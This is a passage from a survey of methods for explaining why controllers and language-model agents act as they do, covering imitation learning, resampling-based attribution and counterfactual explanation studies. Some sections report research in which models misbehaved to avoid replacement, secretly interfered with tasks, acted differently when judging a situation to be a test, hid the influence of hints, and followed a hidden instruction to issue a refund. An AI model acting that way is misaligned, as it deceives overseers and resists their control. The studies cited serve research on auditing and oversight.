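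Edits to the history are most useful in pairs, where one edit should change the action and the other should not. The robot that Yin and colleagues tested responded correctly to both kinds of edit, which suggests that it was making inferences from the history. By contrast, the off-route navigators' success barely changed when everything in the history was replaced, and it doubled when the history was removed.

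An investigator should also test the controller on its own runs. In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to enter a seven-digit password, which required it to track how many buttons it had pressed. A probe could read this count from the policy's network during expert runs. On the policy's own runs, the probe's error was 7.2 times as high if the policy had learned to predict 10 actions at a time, and 2.9 times as high if it had learned to predict 50. The network had partly relied on features that matched the count only when an expert was in control.

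Training the network to represent the correct count made the probe more accurate on new expert runs but lowered the robot's success rate from 56% to 19%. Mark and colleagues conclude that the recordings covered too few of the histories a robot can produce, such as those that include its own mistakes. Accurate probe results on expert runs are therefore poor evidence that the controller has inferred a hidden variable.

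### When a past action is evidence

Habit and inference are hardest to separate when the demonstrator knew something that the imitator cannot see. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The demonstrator knows where the prize is and always opens that box, so anyone watching can infer the prize's location from the demonstrator's choice. An imitator that chooses a box at random and applies the same inference to its own choice becomes certain that it has found the prize, although it has only a one-in-two chance of being right.

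The two ways of updating a belief about a hidden variable θ, after action a and observation o, differ by one factor:

someone else's informed action: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

the controller's own action: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The factor P(a | θ) is the probability that the demonstrator would choose action a if θ were true. It belongs in the calculation only if whoever chose the action knew something about θ. The controller's own action still matters through its effects. In the row of four squares, for example, moving east or west changed where the controller was likely to be.

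*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) shows how the wrong update leads to repetition. In its example, only one of several levers is correct, and a signal after each pull indicates, sometimes wrongly, whether the lever was correct. Suppose there are five levers, the demonstrator pulls the correct one 90% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time, and the signal is wrong 30% of the time. The imitator pulls a lever at random, and the signal indicates that this lever is incorrect.

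If the imitator treats the pull as its own, its belief in that lever falls from 20% to 0.3 / (0.3 + 4 × 0.7), or about 10%. If it treats the pull as the demonstrator's, its belief rises to

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.025 × 0.7) = 0.79

A second pull with the same bad signal raises the imitator's confidence in the lever to 0.98. Its confidence rises with each such pull, even though the signal is evidence against the lever. In some of Swamy and colleagues' simulations, imitators that updated this way were still pulling their first lever after 2,000 steps and were right only one time in five. Imitators that treated their actions as their own eventually matched the demonstrator whenever the signal carried any information.

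Such an imitator applies Bayes' rule on the false assumption that the demonstrator took the past actions, which makes it look like a copycat. The calculation would be correct if the demonstrator had taken them. Swamy and colleagues argue that training on recordings alone cannot guarantee a fix, and that the imitator has to practise in the environment. They doubt that the offline remedies of Wen's and Chuang's teams would necessarily carry over from simulation to the real world.

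Researchers disagree about whether confusion about causes is generally the reason imitators repeat their previous action. Spencer and colleagues argue that de Haan and colleagues' experiments contained no hidden common cause, because the imitator could see everything relevant. In their view, limited data or an inadequate model leads the imitator to rely on its previous action, and feedback then repeats its mistakes, since one mistaken "brake" becomes the input that produces the next.

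A controller can also use its previous action as evidence of something it no longer remembers observing. Suppose a car brakes for a child, who then walks behind a parked van. If the car's memory no longer contains the child but does show that it was braking, it is sensible to keep braking. A copycat would also keep braking, so deleting the child from the earlier video while leaving the braking in place would not distinguish the two controllers. Showing the child safely on the far pavement would be a better test, because the sensible controller would drive on and the copycat would keep braking.

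## Language-model agents with nearly the same transcript

A language-model agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a command line or an email account. At each step, the model receives a transcript containing its instructions, its earlier reasoning and actions, and the tools' output. It then writes its reasoning and chooses the next action. Because the transcript is text, an investigator can change one line and run the agent again, much as Yin and colleagues edited their robot's video. But these agents usually choose their words partly at random, so the second run may end differently even if the edit had no effect.

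### Two runs from the same transcript

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, so two runs from the same transcript should in theory be identical.

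Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several agents ten times on each of 500 software-repair tasks, for 60,000 runs in all. Runs of the same agent on the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their text. For one model, the median first difference came at token 5 at temperature 1 and at token 56 at temperature 0.

In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model wrote the same 93 tokens about a change to Django, a web-programming library. It then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the model searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded. The broader search helped, but nothing in the task or the history explains why the model searched more broadly in only one run.

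*WatchPoint* (2026) made a similar measurement for web-programming agents. It compared an agent working alone with one that received feedback from a simulated user only after a failed first attempt. The first attempts therefore had identical set-ups, also at temperature 0, but on 113 of 980 tasks the first attempt passed in one condition and failed in the other.

When a model gives different answers to the same prompt at temperature 0, the usual cause is that servers process requests in groups. The size of the group affects rounding, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 answers to one prompt at temperature 0 included 80 different texts. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens.

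### Six draws in ten against five in ten

Suppose that an agent chooses action A in 6 of 10 draws after one history and in 5 of 10 after another. If these are the true rates, one run from each history will end in different actions half of the time:

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.50

Two runs that both start from the first history end in different actions 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. Actions therefore differ almost as often when the history is the same as when it changes, so a single pair with different actions doesn't show that the change in history caused the difference. In 20% of mixed pairs, the agent chooses A after the history that makes A less likely and not after the other.

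Ten draws also leave the rates uncertain. A standard 95% interval runs from 31% to 83% for 6 in 10, and from 24% to 76% for 5 in 10, so the two histories might have the same effect. An investigator would need about 390 draws after each history to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 60% and 50%.

If the agent chose A in 90% of draws after one history and 10% after the other, two runs from different histories would differ 82% of the time, and two from the same history only 18%. It would then make sense to look for the cause in the histories. Resampling has to come first because it shows whether the agent chooses A more often after one history than after the other.

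### Giving both runs the same noise

An investigator who controls the random draws can learn more from a single pair. Suppose both runs use the same random number between 0 and 1. After the first history, the agent chooses A if the number is below 0.6. After the second, it chooses A if the number is below 0.5. The actions then differ only when the number falls between 0.5 and 0.6, which happens 10% of the time. When they differ, the difference in histories must be the cause, because the draw was the same.

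For whole texts, *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) uses a method called Gumbel-max sampling. The model adds a random number gᵢ to the logarithm of each token's probability pᵢ and chooses the token with the largest total:

chosen token = the i with the largest log pᵢ + gᵢ

With suitably distributed random numbers, this gives every token its usual probability. The investigator then changes the history and generates the text again with the same values of gᵢ. If the change raises a chosen token's odds against every alternative, the model will choose that token again. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) uses shared random numbers to compare different models, such as two sizes of Llama.

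Sharing noise between similar runs doesn't always make them choose the same token. Suppose tokens X, Y and Z have probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 after one history, and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 after another. If both runs use the same random number between 0 and 1 to pick from the tokens in that order, Y is chosen for numbers from 0.2 to 0.6 in the first case and from 0.4 to 0.8 in the second. The runs choose the same token only 60% of the time, although 80% is possible. Maximal coupling achieves the highest possible rate of agreement, which is 1 minus half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It needs both sets of probabilities at the time of the draw.

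Mahale measured how much agreement the simpler method, which uses a single shared number, loses on artificial distributions, without testing a language model. When the best possible agreement was 82%, the method reached 41% with a vocabulary of 32 tokens. In further tests with vocabularies of up to 100,000 tokens, its agreement fell as low as 0.4%. Of these percentages, only the 82% does not depend on the vocabulary.

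### Causal Agent Replay

Resampling can also help locate the step that mattered within a run. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) treats a run as a causal model. At each step, the agent starts from a state containing the instructions, tool descriptions and transcript so far, samples an action, and receives a tool's reply. At the end of the run, a user-chosen function scores the outcome, for example as 1 if the agent issued an improper refund and 0 if it didn't.

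The method offers five interventions at a chosen step, after which the agent decides everything later afresh:

- draw the action again from the same model;
- force a particular action;
- replace the tool's reply;
- edit the transcript;
- switch to a different model from that step onwards.

The first is the baseline because it changes only the random draw. Replacing a reply or editing the transcript can make the exchange in Miller's theorem.

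In one example, a customer-service agent reads a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Resampling the decision sometimes prevents the refund. Resampling the look-up also appears to prevent it, but only because the agent then makes the decision again. Shah therefore attributes the refund to the latest step at which resampling still has a statistically clear effect, and calls that step the point of commitment.

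Some runs fail only if two steps both go wrong. Suppose each step goes wrong 30% of the time when resampled. In a failed run, resampling the first step also redraws the second, so it avoids failure 91% of the time. Resampling only the second step avoids failure 70% of the time. These figures total 161% because adding them counts some of the responsibility twice.

The Shapley value, which SIP used to divide credit among hidden variables, avoids this. Keeping one mistake while redrawing the other step raises the failure rate from 9% to 30%, and keeping both raises it to 100%. Each step therefore contributes 21 points when added first and 70 when added second, an average of 45.5. In a simulated test of this kind, Shah estimated 44 and 45 points for the two mistakes and about zero for an irrelevant third step. In another simulation, the point-of-commitment rule correctly identified the second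 of three steps as the decisive one.

These tests show that the estimators work on small artificial chains with known answers. Shah also includes a report on a customer-service agent that had absorbed a hidden instruction, but the agent's tools were mocks and the example doesn't measure how often the method is right.

### Direct and total effects

Mahale adopts Shah's five interventions but distinguishes two ways of treating the later steps. Rerunning them measures a step's total effect, including its influence on later decisions, while holding them at their original actions measures its direct effect.

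In Mahale's main example, each of four steps produces a 0 or a 1. Steps 1 and 3 affect nothing. Step 2 retrieves information, and step 4 takes an action that matches step 2 with probability 0.9 and is its opposite otherwise. The outcome is the average of steps 2 and 4. In the run under study, both were 1, so the outcome was 1. The table gives the average change in the outcome from resampling each step.

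| Step | Role | Total effect, fresh noise afterwards | Total effect, same noise afterwards | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | retrieves information | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 3 | none | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | carries out the action | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Resampling step 1 with fresh noise also redraws the retrieval, so a step with no influence gets the same score as the decisive one. Mahale proves that this happens in every run of the chain. Reusing the original noise removes the false effect. Half of step 2's total effect of −0.50 comes from its direct contribution to the outcome, and the other half comes from its influence on step 4.

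But measuring an effect of zero with shared noise doesn't prove that a step had no influence. In about one run in ten, the noise makes step 4 do the opposite of step 2. Changing the retrieval then changes both steps in opposite directions, and the outcome stays at 0.5. The total effect is exactly zero, although the direct effect has a magnitude of 0.25. Resampling also gives an effect of zero for any step that always makes the same choice, however important that choice is.

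Direct effects also have a weakness, because holding step 4 at its original action after changing the retrieval creates a combination that the agent would produce only 10% of the time. This is a milder form of the problem that Grant and colleagues found with patched states.

Mahale also ran Shah's rule on 60 simulated runs of the chain. The rule selected step 4 every time, although step 2 had the largest shared-noise effect in 52 of the runs. Mahale argues that Shah's rule finds where the outcome became settled, while the shared-noise effect finds the step whose own choice made the difference. If step 4 always copied step 2, resampling step 4 would change nothing, and Shah's rule would select step 2 as well.

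A tool reply that differs between two runs of an agent may affect the final action only indirectly, by changing what the agent looked up next. An investigator comparing the two transcripts should therefore say whether they reran the later steps. Mahale has published a plan to test whether ordinary logs can be used to identify the steps with the largest effects, but has not run the experiment because no suitable live system was available.

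### Searching a long transcript

Rerunning every step of a long transcript takes a lot of compute. In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead reveal the transcript to the model piece by piece and record how much each piece raises the probability of the action the agent took. They then remove individual sentences from the most influential pieces.

In one of eight constructed cases, a financial assistant instructed to be frugal recommends a $1,000 chair. The highest-scoring piece of the transcript is an earlier message in which the user reports that an expensive laptop, bought against the assistant's advice, had paid for itself. Sampling the assistant's response repeatedly with and without this message would show how often the message changes the recommendation.

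The relevant part of the history also depends on the question. If an agent cancels a flight booking, the airline's policy may explain why it cancelled, while the user's first message explains which booking number it used. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,396 such questions. The paper's system found the correct source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best general-purpose model tested. The paper describes the system's output as a trace through the visible record, not an account of the causes inside the model.

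### The belief–action gap

An agent may also have the right information and fail to act on it. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,194 decisions from 200 runs by the language model gpt-oss-20b. The agent had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal on a 9 × 9 grid. At every step it received the complete grid and whether it held the key, but no earlier states or actions. The experiment therefore tests whether decoded beliefs explain the agent's actions, and does not test its memory.

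Probes estimated the agent's belief about its position, the key and the door. A separate model inferred how much the agent valued each state from the moves it chose. The belief–action gap is then

gap = expected value of the best action under the belief − expected value of the action taken

In the tiger problem, with one action left after (left, left), opening the right door is worth 6.7 and listening is worth −1, so a controller that listened would have a gap of 7.7.

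Okcu and colleagues measured the gap when they forced the agent to act immediately, and again after it had reasoned. The average gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268. The belief also became harder to decode, as the probe's accuracy for the exact position on new states fell from 34.8% to 13.1%. The better agreement between belief and action therefore did not come from a sharper decoded belief.

The fall in the gap is only modest evidence that reasoning helps the agent act on what it knows. Averaging over more possible states can bring the values of different actions closer together, which makes the gap smaller whatever the agent does. The inferred values are also rough. They predicted 29.2% of new actions before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves.

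Changing the reasoning text had a much clearer effect. In 396 combinations, Okcu and colleagues paired the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had led to a different move. On average, the model gave the move that the transplanted reasoning had originally led to a probability of 60% to 67%, and the move from the original decision 13% to 17%. This shows that the text influenced the choice, but not which of its statements mattered, because the transplanted text may have described a different position on the grid.

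Editing the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, had far less effect. The researchers edited them at the last 12 tokens of reasoning, where a probe could read how settled the choice was. Adding a pattern associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random pattern of equal size. Replacing the whole internal state at those tokens with one from another decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8% of cases. The edit left the earlier reasoning in place, so the model could still use it, and other edits might have worked better.

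### Reasons the agent gives

The transplants show why an agent's written reasoning is evidence about its action. The model writes the reasoning first, then uses it when choosing what to do. But the model can also write a reason that has no effect on the action, or omit something that influenced it.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used resampling to test models' stated reasons in a fictional office scenario, where four models sometimes misbehaved when facing replacement. For each sentence of reasoning, they generated 100 continuations from that point and compared the outcomes with and without the sentence's content. A model often repeats an idea after the sentence expressing it is removed, so they also resampled later sentences until the idea no longer reappeared.

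Sentences about self-preservation were easy to remove, and removing them hardly changed how often the models misbehaved. Removing sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect. A reader who infers from what the model wrote that self-preservation was its motive could therefore be mistaken. These results don't rule out an unstated motive that also influenced the plan.

How an investigator edits a model's reasoning affects what the model does next. Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences changed the final behaviour little, while sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated in that context changed it much more. But Okcu and colleagues could often change a move with one handwritten sentence that named a different move as correct. Okcu's group asked for the move immediately afterwards, whereas Macar's group let the model continue reasoning, so it could ignore or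 correct the insertion.

An influence is harder to find when the model doesn't mention it. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. They selected 40 cases in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from each question and added progressively longer portions of the model's earlier reasoning. The longer the portion, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The hint had affected many small steps, and its influence could not be seen in any single sentence.

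In another experiment, a model read pairs of job applications that were identical except for the candidate's name, which suggested a different sex or ethnicity. Models almost never mention such details as a reason, but the name changed the course of the reasoning, including how often the model raised particular points about the same résumé. One common reason for rejection was that the candidate was overqualified. If the model gives that reason for only one of the two candidates, it is part of how the decisions came to differ, but the résumé alone cannot explain why they did.

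### Inferring that the situation is a test

Whether a situation is real or a test is a hidden variable that an agent may try to infer. In one comparison in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), every run used the same prompt. The prompt placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional workplace where misbehaviour could prevent its replacement, and included an instruction to first consider whether the situation was an evaluation or real.

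| What the model stated | Share of 500 runs | Misbehaved |
|---|---|---|
| The situation was real | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| The situation was an evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |

In the remaining 13.8% of runs, the model gave no conclusion. The percentages correspond to about 59 of 107 runs and 21 of 324, a difference far too large to be due to chance. But the model reached its different conclusions by chance, since the runs began with the same prompt.

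The stated conclusion may not have caused the difference in behaviour. An earlier step in the reasoning could have made the model more likely both to say the situation was real and to misbehave. Anthropic cautions that stated reasoning may not reflect what produced the action. A stronger test would keep the reasoning before the conclusion, resample until the model reached the opposite conclusion, and compare the behaviour that followed.

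The relation may also differ between models and situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports substantial progress on the original scenarios since 2025, but other failures in new simulations. In one simulation, a model secretly interfered with its task in 7 of the 12 runs where it had mentioned that it might be in a test (58%), and in 4 of the 8 where it had not (50%). These rates are close to those in the example of 6 and 5 draws in ten, and Lynch and colleagues call the comparison weak evidence either way.

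Test transcripts can also differ from real ones in ways that reveal they are tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared traditional tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with real use and with simulations of real use. "Metagaming", or reasoning about the evaluation itself, appeared in 0.12% of real traffic and in 0.84% to 76.0% of cases across groups of traditional tests. In the simulations, the rates for this and two other measures of test awareness were all within 2.6 times those in real use. An investigator comparing a test run with a real one should check whether the wording revealed the test before attributing a difference in behaviour to the task.

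## Nearby states where the action changes, tested on people

An investigator who edits a transcript or a video learns which part of one run's past mattered. Many other methods for explaining a controller start from a present state and search for a counterfactual state, a similar one in which the controller would act differently. In Miller's terms, these methods answer the question about a hypothetical alternative, not the one about two actual events. Several groups have tested whether seeing counterfactual states helps people understand a controller.

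### The region where the action stays the same

Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, describe a search for controllers that always take the same action in the same state. The state must be a list of variables. Some are numbers, such as a row on a grid, and others are categories, such as a colour. The distance between two states adds up the differences between the numbers, plus 1 for each category that differs:

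d(s, s′) = Σ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| + (number of categories that differ)

The search then works outwards:

1. Start with the real state and note the controller's action.
2. Try every state one unit away. If the action is the same, add that state to the region and try its neighbours later. If the action differs, record the state and go no further in that direction.
3. Stop when no neighbours are left to try.

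The result has two parts. The robustness region is the connected set of states in which the action stays the same. The minimal counterfactuals are the recorded states closest to the real one.

In one example game, a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid collects a passenger from one of four stops and drives to another. The game has 500 states, each combining the taxi's row and column, the passenger's location (one of the stops or inside the taxi) and the destination. When the taxi is in the top left corner and the passenger is waiting there, a fully trained controller picks the passenger up. It would drive north instead if the taxi were one row down, or south if the passenger were at another stop, so these changes give minimal counterfactuals.

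The robustness region has only three states, which differ in the destination. There are four possible destinations, so the fourth must change the action. That destination is presumably the stop where the passenger is already waiting, a combination that doesn't arise in ordinary play.

When the taxi is one column further right and has to drive to a passenger elsewhere, the trained controller goes south, which is right in many situations, and the region contains 125 states. A half-trained controller wrongly goes north from the same state, and its region contains only that state. But a small region is not in itself a sign of a fault, because some actions, such as picking up a passenger, are right only under exact conditions.

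Elashkin and Grumberg interpret a two-state region in another grid game as a sign that the controller lacks confidence. But the region shows only which action the controller ranks first, and a controller could strongly prefer one action in one state and a different action in a neighboring state.

The method can also help explain why the controller acts differently in two real runs whose final states differ in several variables. Suppose that in a second run the taxi is in the same corner but drives off, and the passenger is at another stop with a different destination. Changing the passenger's location alone is enough to change the action, while most changes of destination alone are not.

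### Close in features, far away in play

The distance above counts changes to variables, not the actions needed to make them. Moving the passenger to another stop counts as one unit, but the taxi would have to pick the passenger up, drive there and let the passenger out. No action by the taxi can change the destination.

Elashkin and Grumberg accept this because they want to examine the controller's rule even in situations that may never arise in play. Training may not have taught the controller to act sensibly in such situations, so its action there may reveal little about its ordinary behaviour. Patched states that a network would never produce by itself raise a similar problem.

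An unreachable state is also useless as advice to someone who wants a different action. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, therefore search for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a counterfactual one. They score each sequence on three measures, and lower scores are better:

L = αR + βF + γS

- Reachability, R, is the number of actions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- Fidelity, F, is 1 minus the probability that the controller itself would choose those actions.
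- Stochastic certainty, S, is 1 minus the probability that the controller will choose the desired action at the end, since chance events may intervene on the way.

Suppose the weights α, β and γ are all 1 and the longest permitted sequence is 20 actions. One route takes two actions, which the controller would choose with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, and leads to the desired action in 9 of 10 simulations. Its score is 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.8. Another route takes one action, which the controller would choose with probability 0.05, and always leads to the desired action. Its score is 0.05 + 0.95 + 0 = 1.0. The search selects the longer route because its score is lower.

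Gajcin and Dusparic tested the method on a small grid game in which the controller has to shoot a dragon, and trees that block the shot can grow back. The search found a counterfactual state for 75% of the requests. In 80 of the 123 failures, a well-trained controller would never take the requested action.

RACCER describes what could happen next to make the controller act differently, whereas a question about two past runs is about what has already happened.

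### Generated game screens

Changing one variable at a time doesn't work for an Atari controller, which receives pixels. Two earlier methods generate a whole new screen instead.

In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) train one network to compress the screen while removing information about the controller's action. A second network rebuilds the screen from the compressed version and the controller's probabilities for each action. To make a counterfactual screen, the method finds a small change in the controller's internal numbers that would make the controller choose another action, then rebuilds the screen with the new probabilities.

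In the game Q\*bert, for example, the character hops between cubes that change colour when it lands on them. One generated screen indicates that the character would have hopped up and left instead of up and right if it had already visited the cube on the right. Some generated screens are impossible, such as one with two submarines in a game that only ever has one. Thirty people rated the realism of Space Invaders screens on a six-point scale, giving generated screens 4.0 on average and real ones 5.0.

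Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, treat finding a similar screen where the controller acts differently as image translation, like turning a horse in a picture into a zebra without changing the background. They group screens by the action the controller takes and train a network to translate screens from one group to another. In one example, Pacman takes a detour to a pill, and the translated screen indicates that it would have taken the direct route if a ghost had not been there. The controller took the intended action on 46% to 70% of the translated screens, compared with 17% to 28% for Olson and colleagues' method.

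These Atari controllers receive the last four frames so that they can detect movement. Huber and colleagues generate only one frame and feed it to the controller four times. This removes all movement from the input, so the method cannot show that a controller acted because of the direction a ghost was moving. The repeated frames, rather than the edited object, could also cause a change of action, since repeated frames alone often made Chuang and colleagues' plain driving imitator stop.

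### Finding flaws and predicting actions

Olson and colleagues asked 60 people who were not machine-learning experts to compare two Space Invaders controllers, one of which was flawed because it could not see its own ship. Participants first watched a video of each controller playing a full game and guessed which was flawed. They then studied 20 screens, each paired with a similar screen on which the controller acted differently, and guessed again. The similar screen was generated for half of the participants and was a real screen from another game for the other half.

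| Answer | Generated screens: before | Generated screens: after | Real screens: before | Real screens: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the flawed controller | 57% | 90% | 63% | 47% |
| Chose the normal controller | 33% | 7% | 30% | 30% |
| Could not tell | 10% | 3% | 7% | 23% |
| Identified the specific flaw | 0% | 60% | 0% | 17% |

Both groups had the same practice, so practice alone cannot explain the first group's improvement. The second group's fall from 63% to 47% could be due to chance. But the task suited the generated screens, because the ship never moved in those made for the flawed controller. A participant could find the flaw by noticing which object never changed, without understanding any particular action.

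Huber and colleagues set a harder task and included a group that saw no counterfactual screens. They trained three Pacman controllers with different rewards, so that one pursued power pills, one avoided ghosts and one hunted the valuable blue ghosts. Participants saw five screens from each controller and chose the objects that mattered most to it. Average scores, out of three, were 0.80 without counterfactuals, 1.18 with Olson and colleagues' screens and 1.65 with the translated screens. The difference between the first and last groups was statistically significant (p = 0.001).

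The size of this benefit is less certain. Each group began with 30 people. Huber and colleagues then excluded anyone who never looked at the counterfactuals, wrote nonsense or finished far too quickly. This removed seven people from the group with translated screens and none from the group without counterfactuals, whose members could not fail the first check. Those left in the group that did best may simply have been more attentive than those in the other group.

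Gajcin and Dusparic tested whether people could predict a controller's next action in the dragon game. Participants studied ten examples, predicted the action in ten new states without help, and then did the same for a second controller. The 63 people who had seen states from RACCER were right 76.2% of the time, and the 58 who had seen states from GANterfactual-RL were right 70.9% of the time (p = 0.0185), a difference of about half a question in ten.

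The study had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show how much either method helped. In automatic tests on this game, the controller took the stated action in only 58% of GANterfactual-RL's states, whereas RACCER discards any state that fails this check. Some participants in the comparison group may therefore have learned from false examples.

### Changes that make no difference

A semifactual is a different state in which the controller would do the same thing. For example, the controller would still have moved left even if the tree had not been there. The states in STACHE's robustness region, apart from the real one, are all semifactuals. They help in comparing two runs because they can rule out a difference that didn't matter, as the comparison edits did for Yin and colleagues' robot.

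*Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, Jeromela and Dusparic, 2024) describes two ways of finding such explanations. One tries possible future actions, and the other replaces the controller's last few actions with different ones. Ninety people, in three groups, learned from nine examples in the dragon game and then predicted the controller's actions.

| Source of the semifactuals | Correct predictions |
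|---|---|
| An existing method for one-step decisions | 68.6% |
| Different past actions | 75.0% |
| Possible future actions | 77.6% |

The differences were not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that the methods are equally good, because the gap between the first and last groups was larger than the gap in the RACCER study, which had about twice as many people in each group. The result also doesn't imply that semifactuals are useless, because everyone in the study saw some.

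### Satisfaction and trust

People who understood a controller better were not necessarily more satisfied with the explanation. In Huber and colleagues' study, participants without counterfactuals rated their satisfaction at 3.77 out of 5, while those who saw Olson and colleagues' screens rated it at 3.20. The translated screens, which had given the best understanding, were no more satisfying than having no counterfactuals. The test for higher satisfaction gave a p-value of 0.996, which suggests that satisfaction was lower. Some participants complained about visual flaws in the screens.

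Huber and colleagues also tested whether people trusted the right controller for a job by asking participants which of two controllers should play for them, either to score more points or to survive longer. The three groups did about equally well. Huber and colleagues suggest that this choice requires knowing the game as well as the controller. Hunting blue ghosts is risky but earns many points, so a player who survives longer may not score more, although people often assume so.

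Gajcin and Dusparic found a similar gap between prediction and choice. Participants had to choose between a controller that kept costs low and one that finished quickly. Those who had seen RACCER's states chose correctly 53% of the time, compared with 59% for the comparison group and 50% expected from guessing. The RACCER group rated its explanations as more useful, detailed and complete, but not as significantly more trustworthy or reliable.

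Ratings of usefulness alone are poor evidence of understanding. In *The Utility of "Even if..." Semifactual Explanation to Optimise Positive Outcomes* (2023), people rated semifactuals as more useful than counterfactuals when the example was a successful loan application, but the comparison did not measure whether semifactuals helped them predict the next decision better.

### When a contrast makes more work

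A contrast can shorten an explanation, but the reader has to keep the second case in mind. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) tested this trade-off in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*. Participants used a decision tree to predict how a controller would move in a maze. A complete tree gave an action at every endpoint, while a contrastive tree gave one only where the controller acted differently from a player called Alice, and elsewhere had the label "same as Alice". Participants had memorised Alice's rule, which was to go up in one half of the maze, down in the other, and stay put if blocked.

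Small trees had four or five endpoints, and large ones had nine or ten.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Which was faster to use | Which people found easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| small | small | no clear difference | complete |
| small | large | complete | complete |
| large | large | complete | no clear difference |
| large | small | no clear difference | no clear difference |

Accuracy did not differ significantly. The contrastive tree never had a clear advantage, even when it was about half the size of the complete one. These results come from 51 people, after Narayanan and colleagues excluded 36 others who failed the practice questions. People who find decision trees difficult may therefore respond differently.

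The contrast was also between two policies rather than two situations facing one policy. The result shows that a contrast is not automatically easier to use, but someone comparing two logs on a screen wouldn't have to memorise either one. Narayanan and colleagues also cite a study by Amitai and Amir in which a summary of the differences between two controllers helped people choose the better one more than two complete summaries did.

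### Causes that lie only in the past

In their earlier survey, Gajcin and Dusparic describe a controller that must pick up a key and open the lock of the same colour. It turns right because it picked up the blue key several steps ago. Suppose that in another run it picked up the red key, reached the same square and turned left. If the state includes which key the controller holds, a search of nearby states can find the reason by changing the key's colour. If the controller has to remember the key, the two present states are identical, and no change to them can explain the difference. A search might still find that the controller would have turned left one square further on, which could be true but would not be a difference between the two runs.

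One remedy is to treat the controller's memory as part of the state. In Azeem and colleagues' maze, changing the node would then be a minimal counterfactual, but the search would still not show which earlier observation had put the controller in that node. A neural network's memory would be harder to use, because few people could understand an explanation based on changing one unnamed number.

Other methods change the past directly. To find semifactuals, Gajcin and colleagues replaced up to three of the controller's previous actions. *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, 2025) adds a version of RACCER that does the same for counterfactuals. But the controllers in the semifactual experiments chose their actions from the present state alone, so changing the past could affect them only by changing that state. The experiments therefore do not test the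 search on a controller that has to remember a key.

Counterfactual methods are also hard to apply to large problems. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have applied counterfactuals in reinforcement learning only to simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games. Gajcin, however, tested them on a simulation of a real bike-sharing system, where the large number of possible actions was a problem for the methods.

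*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists six works that compare a controller's whole sequence of states and actions with an imagined one in which it takes at least one different action. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) makes such comparisons for a simulated swinging arm, among other tasks. In the run it selected as most important, every imagined alternative took longer than the real sequence. Such comparisons help explain why the controller's choices were good, but not why it chose differently in two real runs.

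Olson and colleagues' study comes closest to showing people two real histories. Before seeing any explanation, all 60 participants watched two complete games. Only 36 correctly picked out the flawed controller, and nobody identified the flaw. But the games came from two different controllers, and the researchers had chosen the flaw because it was hard to spot by watching.

The same study also paired real screens, which comes closer to comparing one controller in two situations. For each screen, the researchers searched 25 million recorded steps for the one where the controller's internal numbers were most similar but its action was different. Even so, the two screens often differed in many ways. Some had extra aliens, and others came from a game that had just restarted. The display highlighted the differences but didn't show which one had changed the action, and participants often found it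 confusing.

An investigator could use an exchange test to find the difference that mattered, then show people both runs with only that difference marked. No one seems to have tested whether this would help them.
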